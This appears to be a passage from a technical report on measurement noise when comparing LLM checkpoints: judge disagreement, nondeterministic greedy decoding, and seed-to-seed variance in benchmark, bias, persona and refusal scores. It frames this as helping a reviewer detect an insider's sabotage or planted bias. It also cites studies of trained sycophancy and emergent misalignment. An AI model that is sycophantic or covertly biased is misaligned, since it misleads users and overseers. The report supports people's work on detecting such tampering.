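Single answers are less reliable for judging individual prompts. In Larsen's tests of Llama with a different judge, one answer matched the majority label of all five answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. The second figure slightly overstates the reliability of single answers, because the one answer is also part of the majority. A reviewer who wants a per-prompt profile (a model's response rate on each prompt) therefore needs many answers per prompt, whereas a reviewer who wants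 an average can also make it precise by adding prompts.

Temperature can change the average result as well as the noise, so the reviewer should test both checkpoints at the same temperature. In Larsen's study, full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, possibly because the answers became less coherent.

### Judge error

The 2.4-point ceiling covers only chance differences between answers. Changing the judge can shift the average by much more. Larsen had two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 answers from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They agreed on 89.1% of the answers, but the Llama judge counted 87.0% as refusals and Haiku counted 80.4%. This 6.6-point gap is more than twice the drop in the opening example. The disagreements don't cancel out because most go in one direction. The Llama judge counted 2,520 answers as refusals that Haiku did not, and the reverse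 happened only 203 times.

*MUSE* (2026), which describes a platform for safety testing, reports a similar gap between two judges from the same company. On the same 190 conversation turns, GPT-4o labeled 12.1% as compliance and GPT-5.2 labeled 4.7%. Collecting more answers would not have closed either gap. A reviewer should therefore save the older checkpoint's answers and have one judge label both sets, rather than compare a new score with an old one.

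A judge model can also give different labels to identical answers. In Larsen's study, the judge was Haiku, run at temperature 1, and some prompts had five answers with exactly the same text. Haiku still gave mixed labels to 9 of 154 such prompts for Qwen 2.5, but only 1 of 643 for Llama. This noise averages out over many prompts, but its size evidently depends on the model under test.

Judge errors shrink the measured difference between two checkpoints even when they are equally common for both. If the judge correctly labels a share a of compliant answers and mislabels a share b of refusals as compliance, a true shift appears (a − b) times as large. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, a five-point shift looks like three points. For a judge that labels at random, a equals b, and no real change in the model would show up in its scores. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,442 human-labeled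 answers and found that, on adversarial prompts, they did only slightly better than chance on average. They also greatly overestimated how often attacks succeeded.

Errors can also affect one checkpoint more than the other. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless tasks, including ARC, a science quiz with one-letter answers. Some of the resulting models replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge Llama Guard labeled many of these replies unsafe. The most accurate 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on ARC had a harmfulness rate of 48.7%, up from 27.0% before fine-tuning. A reviewer who looked only at the scores might suspect sabotage when the model had merely lost the ability to write sentences. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also measuring the perplexity of the answers. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns a text low probability,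 which often means the text is incoherent.

The choice of test and the definition of safety can reverse a conclusion. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school math, it became less harmful than the original on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on another set of plainly harmful requests. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained to follow instructions, harmfulness fell during training while compliance rose. This can happen because a model can respond to a dangerous request with harmless advice. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore splits safety into six criteria, including outright refusal and adequate warnings.

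Using several judges helps only partly. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) used a panel of seven, whose Fleiss' kappa was 0.23, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Keeping only the answers with high-confidence labels raised kappa to 0.81. But such filtering tends to remove borderline answers, where a small change in refusals is most likely to appear. When Larsen kept only answers on which both judges agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, and Larsen warns that some of the discarded flips may have been real.

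### Greedy decoding is not always repeatable

The models in Larsen's study flipped on 5% to 12% of prompts even at temperature 0. The judge caused some of those flips, but the models' answers also varied between runs. Llama gave the same answer all five times on 73% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 did so on 18%.

Larsen suspects rounding errors, which vary with the number of prompts that a server processes together in a batch. These errors only slightly change the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes token probabilities, so greedy decoding picks a different token only when the top two logits are nearly equal. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the same texts through a model of half a billion parameters, alone and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, all among the 4.3% of positions where the top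 two logits differed by less than 0.05. When they ran the texts alone a second time, nothing changed.

Less precise number formats make the problem worse. On one GPU, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 changed tokens in BF16 (a common 16-bit format), 45 in the more precise FP16, and none in 32-bit FP32. The BF16 rate is about 1% per token, so if changes were independent, about 63% of 100-token answers would contain at least one.

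A quick check can miss the effect of batching. For texts of 512 tokens, batching had no effect at any batch size tested. At 384 tokens, it changed the logits at about half of the positions in batches of 8 or 16 and at none in batches of 32. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similarly irregular case in which an answer changed at token 58 in a batch of 8 but stayed the same in batches of 32 and 128. That was a single prompt, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

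The effect on scores depends heavily on answer length. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 0.9 points for two ordinary chat models. For a reasoning model, which writes long chains of thought, the standard deviation was 9.2 points on AIME'24, a competition with 30 problems. Independent random answers to 30 problems can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so scores varied about as much under greedy decoding as they could have under sampling. In FP32 the variation disappeared on AIME'24 and was at most 0.23 points on MATH500.

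*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 sampling seeds each and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds, with the largest on AIME'24. A standard deviation of 15 points far exceeds the ceiling for 30 independent answers, so the upper figures may be differences between the best and worst seeds' scores.

Batching affects refusals less than it affects these math scores. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, compared greedy answers under different batch conditions in three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Automatic scoring found that the safety label changed in 0.51% of cases. Kadadekar then read 63 apparent flips and judged only 17 to be real changes in behavior; most of the others were refusals worded differently. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, which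 could move an average by at most 0.16 points, and only if every flip went the same way. However, only one person reviewed the answers, and the uncorrected rates across 15 models ranged from zero to 2.4%.

Kadadekar also reran 55 of the apparent flips on another server. The standard software reproduced 22 of them, and a version that always adds numbers in the same order reproduced none. A reviewer can use such software or FP32, which takes roughly twice the memory and computation. Yuan and colleagues recommend either FP32 or repeated sampling at a temperature above zero. Repeating a greedy test on the same hardware with the same batches is not a substitute, because it may return the same score every time, making s_eval appear to be zero even though another batch size would have given a different score.

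### What error bars add

Repeated tests with the same prompts show how much the answers vary, but not how much the score depends on the choice of prompts. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true/false questions correctly and never change an answer. Repeated tests would show a constant two-point gap, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse it.

If prompts come in groups of m, such as paraphrases of one request, and scores within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the average score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as for independent prompts. Miller found that on MGSM, a test of 250 math problems, each in ten languages, the correct standard error was 1.9 times the one calculated by assuming independence, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations. The ratio was 1.1 on a reading test with about three questions per passage.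 The library *evalci* can apply this correction and also treats repeated answers to one prompt as a group.

Repeated answers are especially useful when two checkpoints are closely related, because the same prompts are difficult for both. Wang compared two training runs that started from one checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The choice of tasks contributed only about a sixth as much noise as the variation between answers to the same task, so averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total noise to about 24% of its original size. In Miller's example, which has less similar models and 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

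On a multiple-choice question, the tester can avoid answer noise by using a continuous score, the probability of the correct answer, instead of sampling an answer. Miller shows that this gives the same precision as an unlimited number of samples, but it doesn't work when the model reasons before it answers. A refusal has no single correct token, so the probability of an opening such as "I can't" at best approximates the probability of a refusal.

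*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of score on ten models pretrained with different seeds. The ratio of the average score to its standard deviation across seeds was higher for continuous scores on every benchmark, and on the full ARC-Challenge science test it rose from 46 to 382. Much of the gain comes from including the score a model would get by guessing. Subtracting that 25% from both kinds of score shrinks the improvement on ARC-Challenge from eightfold to about one and a half times, and on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, the continuous score then does worse. A reviewer would therefore gain less from continuous scores than the reported ratios suggest.

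### The missing second training run

All 20 of Larsen's answers to a prompt come from the same training run, so they can't show how a second Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a new seed, would have answered. In the Greek reasoning models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained, the variance between training runs was about twice the variance from the choice of test items. If the two are independent, an error bar that covers both should be about 1.7 times as wide as one that covers only the choice of test items.

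## Repeated training runs: benchmark scores

Measuring the run-to-run standard deviation directly means training one recipe many times, which takes the least compute with small models. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-large, a 340-million-parameter model, 2,100 times across four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Each run added a new output layer to the model. Runs on the same task differed only in two seeds, one for the new layer's random starting weights and one for the data order. They trained every combination of 25 sets of starting weights and 25 data orders on each of the three smaller tasks, and of 15 and 15 on the largest. The table gives standard deviations on a 100-point scale.

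| Task | Training examples | All runs | Starting weights fixed | Data order fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 3,700 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 2,500 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 8,600 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| SST (sentiment) | 67,000 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Starting weights and data order contributed about equally to the spread in scores. Fixing either one barely reduced the spread, and on RTE roughly 90% or more of the variance remained. Most of the RTE variance came from particular combinations of starting weights and data order rather than from either one alone.

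Dodge and colleagues also report that some seeds are better than others. Their significance test compares the best seed with the worst, but the best and worst of 25 seeds differ a lot by chance alone. Better evidence is that one set of starting weights ranked first by average score on two tasks, second on another and third on the last.

This experiment differs from how current assistants are usually fine-tuned. Full fine-tuning of an assistant adds no randomly initialized output layer, and developers often train on far more than a few thousand examples. On the three small tasks, some runs failed partway and scored about as well as always guessing the most common answer, which accounts for part of the large spread. The spread of 0.28 points on SST, the task with the most data, may be a better guide to a successful modern run than the 7 points on RTE.

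When a developer trains several models and releases the best one, its score is usually higher than a typical run's. In the experiment, the best BERT run on RTE scored 77.3, while earlier papers had reported about 70 for the same model and settings. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a reviewer who compares it with new replicates may see a drop caused only by the selection.

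### Equal averages, different answers

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned all the weights of RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks from GLUE and the harder SuperGLUE. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.07 points on QQP, a set of question pairs, to 18.2 points on SuperGLUE's version of RTE. They call this measure a variance, but their formula takes a square root.

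Failed runs probably explain the largest spread. The average on that task was 69.6%. Three runs near 85% and two near 47% would produce both that average and that spread. The same model averaged 84% on GLUE's version of RTE.

Zhou and colleagues also measured whether individual predictions agree. For runs A and B and N test items,

consistency = (1/N) × (number of items on which A and B give the same prediction)

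On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, accuracy averaged 85.05% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points. Consistency, averaged over the ten possible pairs of runs, was 94.8%, so two runs with nearly the same score gave different answers to about one question in 19 on average. When two runs disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one is right, so their scores are nearly the same if each is right on about half of the disagreements.

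Zhou and colleagues add a second measure, "correct-consistency", which is the share of items that both runs answer correctly. When a question has only two possible answers, this equals the average accuracy minus half the disagreement rate, so it adds no information beyond those two numbers. For BoolQ it is 85.05 − 2.61 = 82.44%, as they report.

The disagreement rate also roughly predicts how much the scores will vary. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) retrained a 7-billion-parameter model using QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a model with compressed weights. Runs that differed only in seed disagreed on 16 to 32 of 1,000 predictions. If 24 disagreements randomly favor one run or the other, the difference between the two runs' scores has a standard deviation of √24, or 4.9 items. The standard deviation of each run's score is then 3.5 items, or 0.35 points. The measured standard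 deviations were 0.12 to 0.38 points.

The answers to only 6.2% of the test questions ever changed with the seed, and all nine runs at the three larger training-set sizes got the same 18 questions wrong. Seed variation was evidently concentrated in a small group of questions. A reviewer who knows which questions are stable could learn more from a changed answer to one of them than from a small change in the average score.

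### Three runs of a Greek reasoning model

Kirouane and Petrocheilos built five new training sets to fix an apparent loss of accuracy in their Greek reasoning models before testing whether the differences exceeded chance. They then trained one configuration three times with different seeds. The base model was a Qwen mixture-of-experts model with 36 billion parameters, about 4 billion active for each token. They trained it with LoRA for one pass through about 59,000 examples of worked reasoning and tested it on 1,000 Greek questions with greedy decoding.

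| Measure | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (%) | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
| Logic score (%) | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| Missing answer line (%) | 10 | 41 | 3 |
| Greek share of reasoning text | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average scores have a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the sampling error of a test this size at ±3.4 points and describe the variation from training as roughly twice as large. An average over 1,000 independent questions can't have a standard error near 3.4 points, so that figure is more likely a 95% interval, with a standard error of about 1.7. In that case, the run-to-run standard deviation is 2.5 times the standard error, and an error bar that covers both sources would be 2.7 times as wide as one for the questions alone. It would be only 1.7 times as wide if the variance from training were twice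 the sampling variance.

Nearly all of the spread comes from seed 43; the other two scores differ by 0.2 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that this looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. If scores were normally distributed, two of three runs would fall this close together relative to the third only about 4% of the time. This is weak evidence for their suggestion, because the pattern was noticed only after the scores were in.

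Seed 43's average score was 7.6 points below that of the other two runs, mainly because of its lower logic score. Logic accounts for about 6.5 of those points if the average gives equal weight to mathematics, commonsense and logic. On mathematics and commonsense together, the three runs averaged 86.2%, 85.3% and 87.6%, with a standard deviation of only 1.2 points.

The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that changing the seed can shift a model's default answer. In one case, the share of true statements that a model labeled as true fell from 84.7% to 17.3% because it had started answering "unknown", while its results on the other two classes stayed the same. They do not regard this as a loss of ability, but a reviewer who saw only the average might mistake such a shift for a general decline.

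Using the sample-size formula with 90% power, they calculate that detecting their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per side, and that detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. Both seed counts depend on a standard deviation estimated from three runs. The 95% interval they give for that standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so detecting the 6.3-point effect could take from 3 to about 400 seeds per side. If occasional failures cause the spread, the interval's assumption of a normal distribution is also wrong.

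Three runs are enough to show that a single-run difference of six or seven points is unreliable for this recipe, because identical runs differed by as much as 7.7 points. They can't establish how often a run fails, since one failure in three is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also use the 7.7-point range as a reference point for other recipes and model families, but acknowledge that they are assuming it applies to them.

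All three fine-tuned models reasoned in Greek, whereas the base model never did in 1,000 attempts. The Greek share can't exceed 1.00, so some of its stability is unavoidable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos therefore point to the length of the reasoning, which has no such ceiling. The three models' lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words. Relative to the mean, however, length varied about as much as accuracy did (7% and 6%). Length is the more useful measure because fine-tuning changed it so much. The base model's median was 1,010 words, about 80 standard deviations above the fine-tuned average, while its accuracy was close to that of the better fine-tuned runs.

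How useful a measure is for detecting a change therefore depends on how large the expected change is relative to the spread between runs. Behavioral measures can vary widely between runs. For example, the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%.

One difference in accuracy persisted across repeated runs. Six models trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6%, while nine that went through a second phase, which added ordinary conversations, averaged 66.7%. Of the 5,005 ways to choose six models out of 15, only about four produce a gap this large (p = 0.0008). The six models include all three seed replicates, one of which is the low run.

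One weakness of this comparison is that the training data version also differed between models. Comparing only models trained on the same version leaves 16 possible arrangements, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.0625, and the result is p = 0.125. The order reversed in OpenAI's gpt-oss, though with only one run per recipe.

### Training close to failure

The spread can depend heavily on the quality of the training data. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained Llama-2-7B with QLoRA to classify restaurant and other business reviews as positive or negative. The 10,000 training examples had either correct labels or 40% of their labels flipped.

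| Seed | Accuracy, correct labels (%) | Accuracy, 40% flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5 | 95.7 |
| 22 | 94.5 | 83.5 |
| 7 | 94.0 | 27.2 |

The standard deviation is 0.3 points with correct labels and 37 points with flipped labels. With flipped labels, one model's score didn't drop, another's dropped moderately, and the third's fell well below the 50% expected from guessing. The third model therefore either tended to choose the wrong label or often wrote something that wasn't a label. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* suggests that this much noise puts training near a threshold, where the seed determines whether a model learns the task.

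Replicates therefore need the same data as the original run, errors included. A reviewer who cleans the file before retraining could get a noise floor that is far too low. Altered data can change the spread of scores as well as the average. The formula for comparing two recipes assumes that both have the same standard deviation, which is far from true in an experiment like this one. Averages would also hide what happened, since the three models trained on flipped labels average 69% and none scored near that.

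### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Four papers from 2026 repeated reinforcement-learning runs with three seeds per recipe. *The Illusion of Diversity* trained models on mathematics, *PRIOR* on questions about images, *Correctness vs Efficiency* on programming, and *SVR* on checking their own answers. *SD-Search* used five seeds for models that answer questions by searching for information. The table gives standard deviations of overall scores across training seeds.

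| Source | Task and model size | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | Mathematics, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.5 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | Mathematics, 7 billion | 0.4 |
| *PRIOR* | Image questions, 7 billion | 0.2 or 1.1, depending on the starting checkpoint |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Programming, 7 billion | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Programming, 32 billion | 0.2 to 0.5 |
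| *SVR* | Self-checking, seven tests | 0.7 |
| *SD-Search* | Search, 3 billion | 0.8 |

These spreads are much smaller than the 4.4 points in the Greek study, but they reflect less of the training process. Where runs start from the same supervised checkpoint, changing the reinforcement-learning seed shows only the variation that reinforcement learning adds. Averaging over several tests also reduces the spread. In *SD-Search*, standard deviations were 0.6 to 1.0 points on test sets with more than 3,000 questions and 2.2 to 2.8 points on one with 125. The much larger spreads in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* came from sampling seeds at test time, not from training.

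*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a self-published book about reinforcement learning on one or a few GPUs, uses a much higher seed standard deviation of about 5 points. By Verma's calculation, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per side, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99. Small tests may explain part of the difference. In Verma's projects, the ranking of models changed when a test grew from 36 questions to 500. Verma also argues that papers mostly report runs that worked, which would make published spreads look smaller than those developers encounter.

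The right noise floor depends on which training stages the two checkpoints share. Kirouane and Petrocheilos gave one of their finished models further reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose from 73.7% to between 77.0% and 77.2% with three reward schemes that included correctness, but only to 74.0% with random rewards. They don't claim that the gain of about 3.4 points is real, because it is smaller than the 7.7-point range between their supervised runs. But all four reinforcement learning runs started from the same checkpoint, so the supervised stage added no variation between them. If reinforcement learning varies as little here as in the table, the gain may well be real. However, the four runs also used the same seed, so they don't measure how much reinforcement learning varies from seed to seed.

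The starting checkpoint might affect the spread as well as the score. *PRIOR* applied the same reinforcement learning to two supervised checkpoints and found standard deviations of 0.19 and 1.08 points. This difference could be due to chance. With three runs per checkpoint and normally distributed scores, a ratio at least this extreme would occur about 6% of the time even if the true spreads were equal. *AQLoRA* (2026), which compares two ways of training compressed models, found a similarly large difference that shrank as runs were added. With three runs each, one method's variance was 71 times the other's (p = 0.03), but the ratio fell to 1.9 with four runs each and 1.2 with six.

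Using the same seeds on both sides of a comparison can reduce the noise. *The Illusion of Diversity* trained its own method and standard GRPO with the same three seeds. At 1.5 billion parameters, the two methods' scores had standard deviations of 0.60 and 0.46 points. If the runs were independent, the difference between the methods would have a standard deviation of about 0.76 points. With matched seeds, the differences were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.17. A reviewer who retrains with and without a suspicious file may benefit less, because removing examples usually changes the order of the rest even when the seed is the same.

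The way a model fails can also change between runs while its overall score stays steady. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the success rates of the 32-billion-parameter models had standard deviations of at most 0.5 points. The paper also divided failures into wrong answers and programs that used too much time or memory, and these figures varied by up to 3.3 points.

### Data size, model size and LoRA

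More training data tends to reduce the spread, but the evidence is weak. Across 13 tasks, Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of −0.25 between the logarithm of training set size and the standard deviation. With so few tasks, the 95% interval runs from about −0.70 to 0.35. The correlation between size and consistency was 0.41, which is also compatible with zero. Dodge and colleagues' runs varied far less on SST than on the smaller tasks, but SST also differs from those tasks in subject and difficulty.

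Seed variation can look like a benefit from more training data, as it did in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*. The original experiment used one run with seed 42 at each of four training-set sizes. Error rates ranged from 3.5% to 4.9%, with the lowest at 2,600 examples. When three new seeds were run, the average error rates for the four sizes were 3.97%, 4.03%, 4.07% and 4.07%, and the best size varied by seed.

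Larger models may vary less. In each of the three recipes in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the 32-billion-parameter model had a smaller spread than the 7-billion-parameter one. *The Illusion of Diversity* found almost no difference in spread between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The Greek model varied widely despite having 36 billion parameters, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Its mixture-of-experts design might have contributed, but Kirouane and Petrocheilos didn't test a comparable model without it.

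*How Small Can You Go?* (2026) concludes that LoRA scores vary more between runs at lower ranks. The rank is the number of dimensions in which LoRA's added matrices can change a weight matrix. For a 60-million-parameter model trained to write database queries, the standard deviation was 0.8 points with full fine-tuning, 4.1 with LoRA at rank 4, and 6.3 with LoRA at rank 2.

The individual scores make this conclusion less certain. They were 38.6%, 27.8% and 27.6% at rank 2, and 45.8%, 38.6% and 38.8% at rank 4. Seed 42 scored highest at both ranks and under full fine-tuning, while the other two seeds always agreed to within 0.2 points. Seed 42 may have given a favorable data order, or the original runs may have differed from the repeats in some other way. Two LoRA versions with compressed weights had standard deviations of only 0.6 and 1.5 points, so LoRA doesn't always increase the spread.

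In a larger experiment, an unsuitable learning rate, which sets the size of each update, appears to have caused low scores in some LoRA runs. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained 400-million-parameter models to label prompts as safe or unsafe, with up to 15 seeds per condition. The standard deviations differed about fivefold between conditions, and some LoRA runs formed a tail of low scores. At the learning rates chosen in advance, full fine-tuning led LoRA by 2 to 3 points. They then used the same search to choose a learning rate for each method on one of their two model types. With the new rates, every LoRA run on that type scored within one point of full fine-tuning's median.

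Holding the seed fixed doesn't always reduce the spread. On the small model phi-1.5, *AQLoRA* found a standard deviation of 0.24 points across three runs with the same seed and 0.25 across six runs with different seeds, though three runs are too few to show that the two spreads are equal. The training software could add numbers in a different order each time, so rounding could vary between runs with the same seed. Chang and colleagues found that rounding mattered much less than data order in their safety-trained models, so the relative importance of the two sources seems to depend on the training setup.

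## Repeated training runs: sentiment, bias, persona and broad misalignment

If an insider trains a model to favor a politician or a company, the change is more likely to appear in the model's tone toward that subject, its stereotypes or its apparent personality than in its mathematics scores, which the insider has no reason to change. Tests of these qualities have no correct answers, so researchers score them in several ways. Few have repeated training to measure how much the scores vary with the seed.

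### What a point means on each scale

To measure sentiment toward a named person or group, the model writes many short texts about them, and a classifier or judge rates each one, for example from −1 (hostile) to 1 (favorable). A rise of 0.1 in the average could mean that every text became slightly warmer, or that one text in 20 switched from fully hostile to fully favorable. Subtracting the average for comparable people removes any general change in tone. The 0.28-point spread that Dodge and colleagues found on SST can't be used to estimate how much this average varies between seeds, because SST tests how accurately a model classifies existing reviews.

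StereoSet, a test of stereotypes, offers a model three ways to complete a text: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it and one that makes no sense. The language score L is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a sensible completion. The stereotype score S is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype, so 50 is neutral. The overall score is

L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

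With L = 85 and S = 60, the overall score is 68, and one more point of stereotyping lowers it by 1.7.

Other bias tests measure how strongly a model links each occupation with women rather than men, then report how closely those results correlate with the real share of women in each job. A correlation of 0 means the two are unrelated, and 1 means the model's associations follow the employment figures exactly. A rise of 0.1 does not mean that the model stereotypes 10% more people.

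Questionnaires ask the model to agree or disagree with statements. On a typical test of the Big Five personality traits, answers run from 1 to 5, and a one-point rise in a trait score means the average answer moved by one category. The Political Compass Test places a model on an economic and a social axis, each running from −10 to 10. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) classified 88,110 responses from 11 models and found that measures of political bias often changed with the wording of the prompt. A reviewer should therefore test many wordings. The paper also criticizes the Political Compass Test as scientifically invalid.

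A judge model can also rate a trait directly from the answers, usually from 0 to 100. *PERSONA* (2026) checked such ratings of the Big Five traits using judges from three organizations. The judges agreed closely on how the ratings changed as the traits were strengthened. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) averaged all the scores a judge could give, weighted by their probabilities, to reduce the noise from sampling a single score. It then counted answers scoring below 30 as misaligned, on a scale where 100 is fully aligned. The misalignment rate therefore changes when an answer falls from 31 to 29, but not when one falls from 95 to 35.

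Persona vectors measure traits inside the model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) computes one as

v = (mean activation for answers that show the trait) − (mean activation for answers that don't)

where an activation is the list of numbers that the model computes internally at a given layer, averaged over the words of the answer. To score some new activations a, a tester projects them onto this direction:

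score = a · v / ‖v‖

These scores have no natural unit, and *Neural Transparency* (2025) found that their scales differed substantially between traits even after dividing by the length of v. A reviewer should therefore report each change as a multiple of that trait's run-to-run standard deviation, and use one fixed vector for every checkpoint. The vector may also reflect differences other than the trait. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) warn in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* that their misalignment direction may include differences in content or style, and they don't treat it as a direct measure of misalignment.

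### Gender bias in replicated BERT models

The best evidence on how bias varies with the seed comes from older models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) pretrained BERT-large with five seeds and fine-tuned each model with 20 more, giving 100 models per task. On rating how similar two sentences are, the gender correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while task scores ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. On deciding whom a pronoun refers to, the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and task scores ranged from 0.960 to 0.965.

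A reviewer whose checkpoints share a pretrained base needs to know how much of this variation comes from fine-tuning. The paper reports an F statistic for each measure, which compares the variation between pretraining seeds with the variation within them. With 20 fine-tuning runs per pretraining seed, the estimated share of the variance due to pretraining is

(F − 1) / (F − 1 + 20)

For the gender correlations, F was 9.66 and 7.91, which puts the pretraining seed's share of the variance at 30% and 26%. Most of the variance therefore came from the fine-tuning seed, unlike in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, where the pretraining seed dominated. Five pretraining seeds are too few for a precise estimate, but models fine-tuned from the same base clearly still varied.

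If the sentence-similarity results are roughly normally distributed, a range of 0.4 among 100 models implies a standard deviation of about 0.08, or 0.07 for models with the same base. Even with unlimited replicates, a reviewer testing one suspect model could detect a shift with 80% power only if it were at least about 0.19. The reviewer would usually miss a change in correlation from 0.4 to 0.5.

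Some of this seed variation looks like deliberate bias. Among 20 fine-tuned copies of one base model, the main pattern of disagreement explained 22% of the variation in similarity scores. The extremes of this pattern separated models that treated "a man" and "a nurse" as contradictory from models that did not. Even if several gender-related answers all move in the stereotypical direction, a reviewer can't rule out chance on that basis alone.

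StereoSet needs no fine-tuning, so its results for the five pretrained models show only the effect of pretraining. Their overall scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the six best models on the public leaderboard at the time. If the scores are normally distributed, that range suggests a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Scores for individual categories, such as gender or religion, varied more than the overall scores.

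Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT-base with 25 seeds and trained five pronoun classifiers on each model. Accuracy was 62.6 ± 1.2%, while the gender correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. They then trained each model further on text with randomly swapped pronoun genders, and the average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001).

This drop of 0.162 would be hard to detect by comparing one treated model with one untreated model from a different pretraining seed. The reported range implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.12 to 0.15, depending on whether it covers the 25 pretrained models or all 125 classifiers. The difference between two unrelated models would then have a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.22, as large as the drop or larger. Sellam and colleagues could detect the drop because they compared each of 25 models with its own earlier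 version.

The second comparison by Sellam and colleagues shows why the choice of test items also matters. Models pretrained from the start on the swapped text had a correlation 0.064 lower than models that received it only at the end. The p-value for this difference was 0.132, but it fell to 0.005 when they considered only the variation between seeds and ignored that the test covers just 60 occupations.

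These models are far smaller than current assistants and don't hold conversations, so the sizes of these spreads may not carry over to assistants. But the experiments show that models with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in bias. Among the 100 sentence-similarity models, the rank correlation between accuracy and gender bias was only 0.21, and on the pronoun task it was 0.08.

### Political slant, sycophancy and personality

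A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no run-to-run standard deviation for political slant, sentiment toward a named person, personality questionnaires or persona vectors. Until someone publishes these figures, a reviewer has to estimate them by training and testing replicates. The spread in refusals or accuracy can't be used instead, because different measures can vary by very different amounts even within one set of models.

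*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) fine-tuned models on political and nonpolitical text and found that fine-tuning and prompt wording changed their political scores significantly, while sampling settings seemed to matter less. The difference between a model before and after a single fine-tuning run reflects both the data and chance variation from the seed, so it doesn't give an upper or lower bound on the effect of either.

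The closest evidence on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, comes from Africa and Mani's *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026). They trained models to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems, then measured how often the models also confirmed incorrect ones. They then trained the models to be more consistent with themselves. They used five seeds for the models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

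Africa and Mani report that the standard deviations of the changes often exceeded the means, but their overall figures combine different models and training methods as well as different seeds. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction training and fell by 0.2 points in the versions with it, so differences between models alone could produce a large spread. Africa and Mani also excluded runs in which the first stage failed to produce the intended bad behavior, which removes some of the seed variation.

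*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) generally ran three seeds per experiment and reported only the mean result, which hides the variation between seeds. Publishing the three individual results would require no extra training.

### Emergent misalignment

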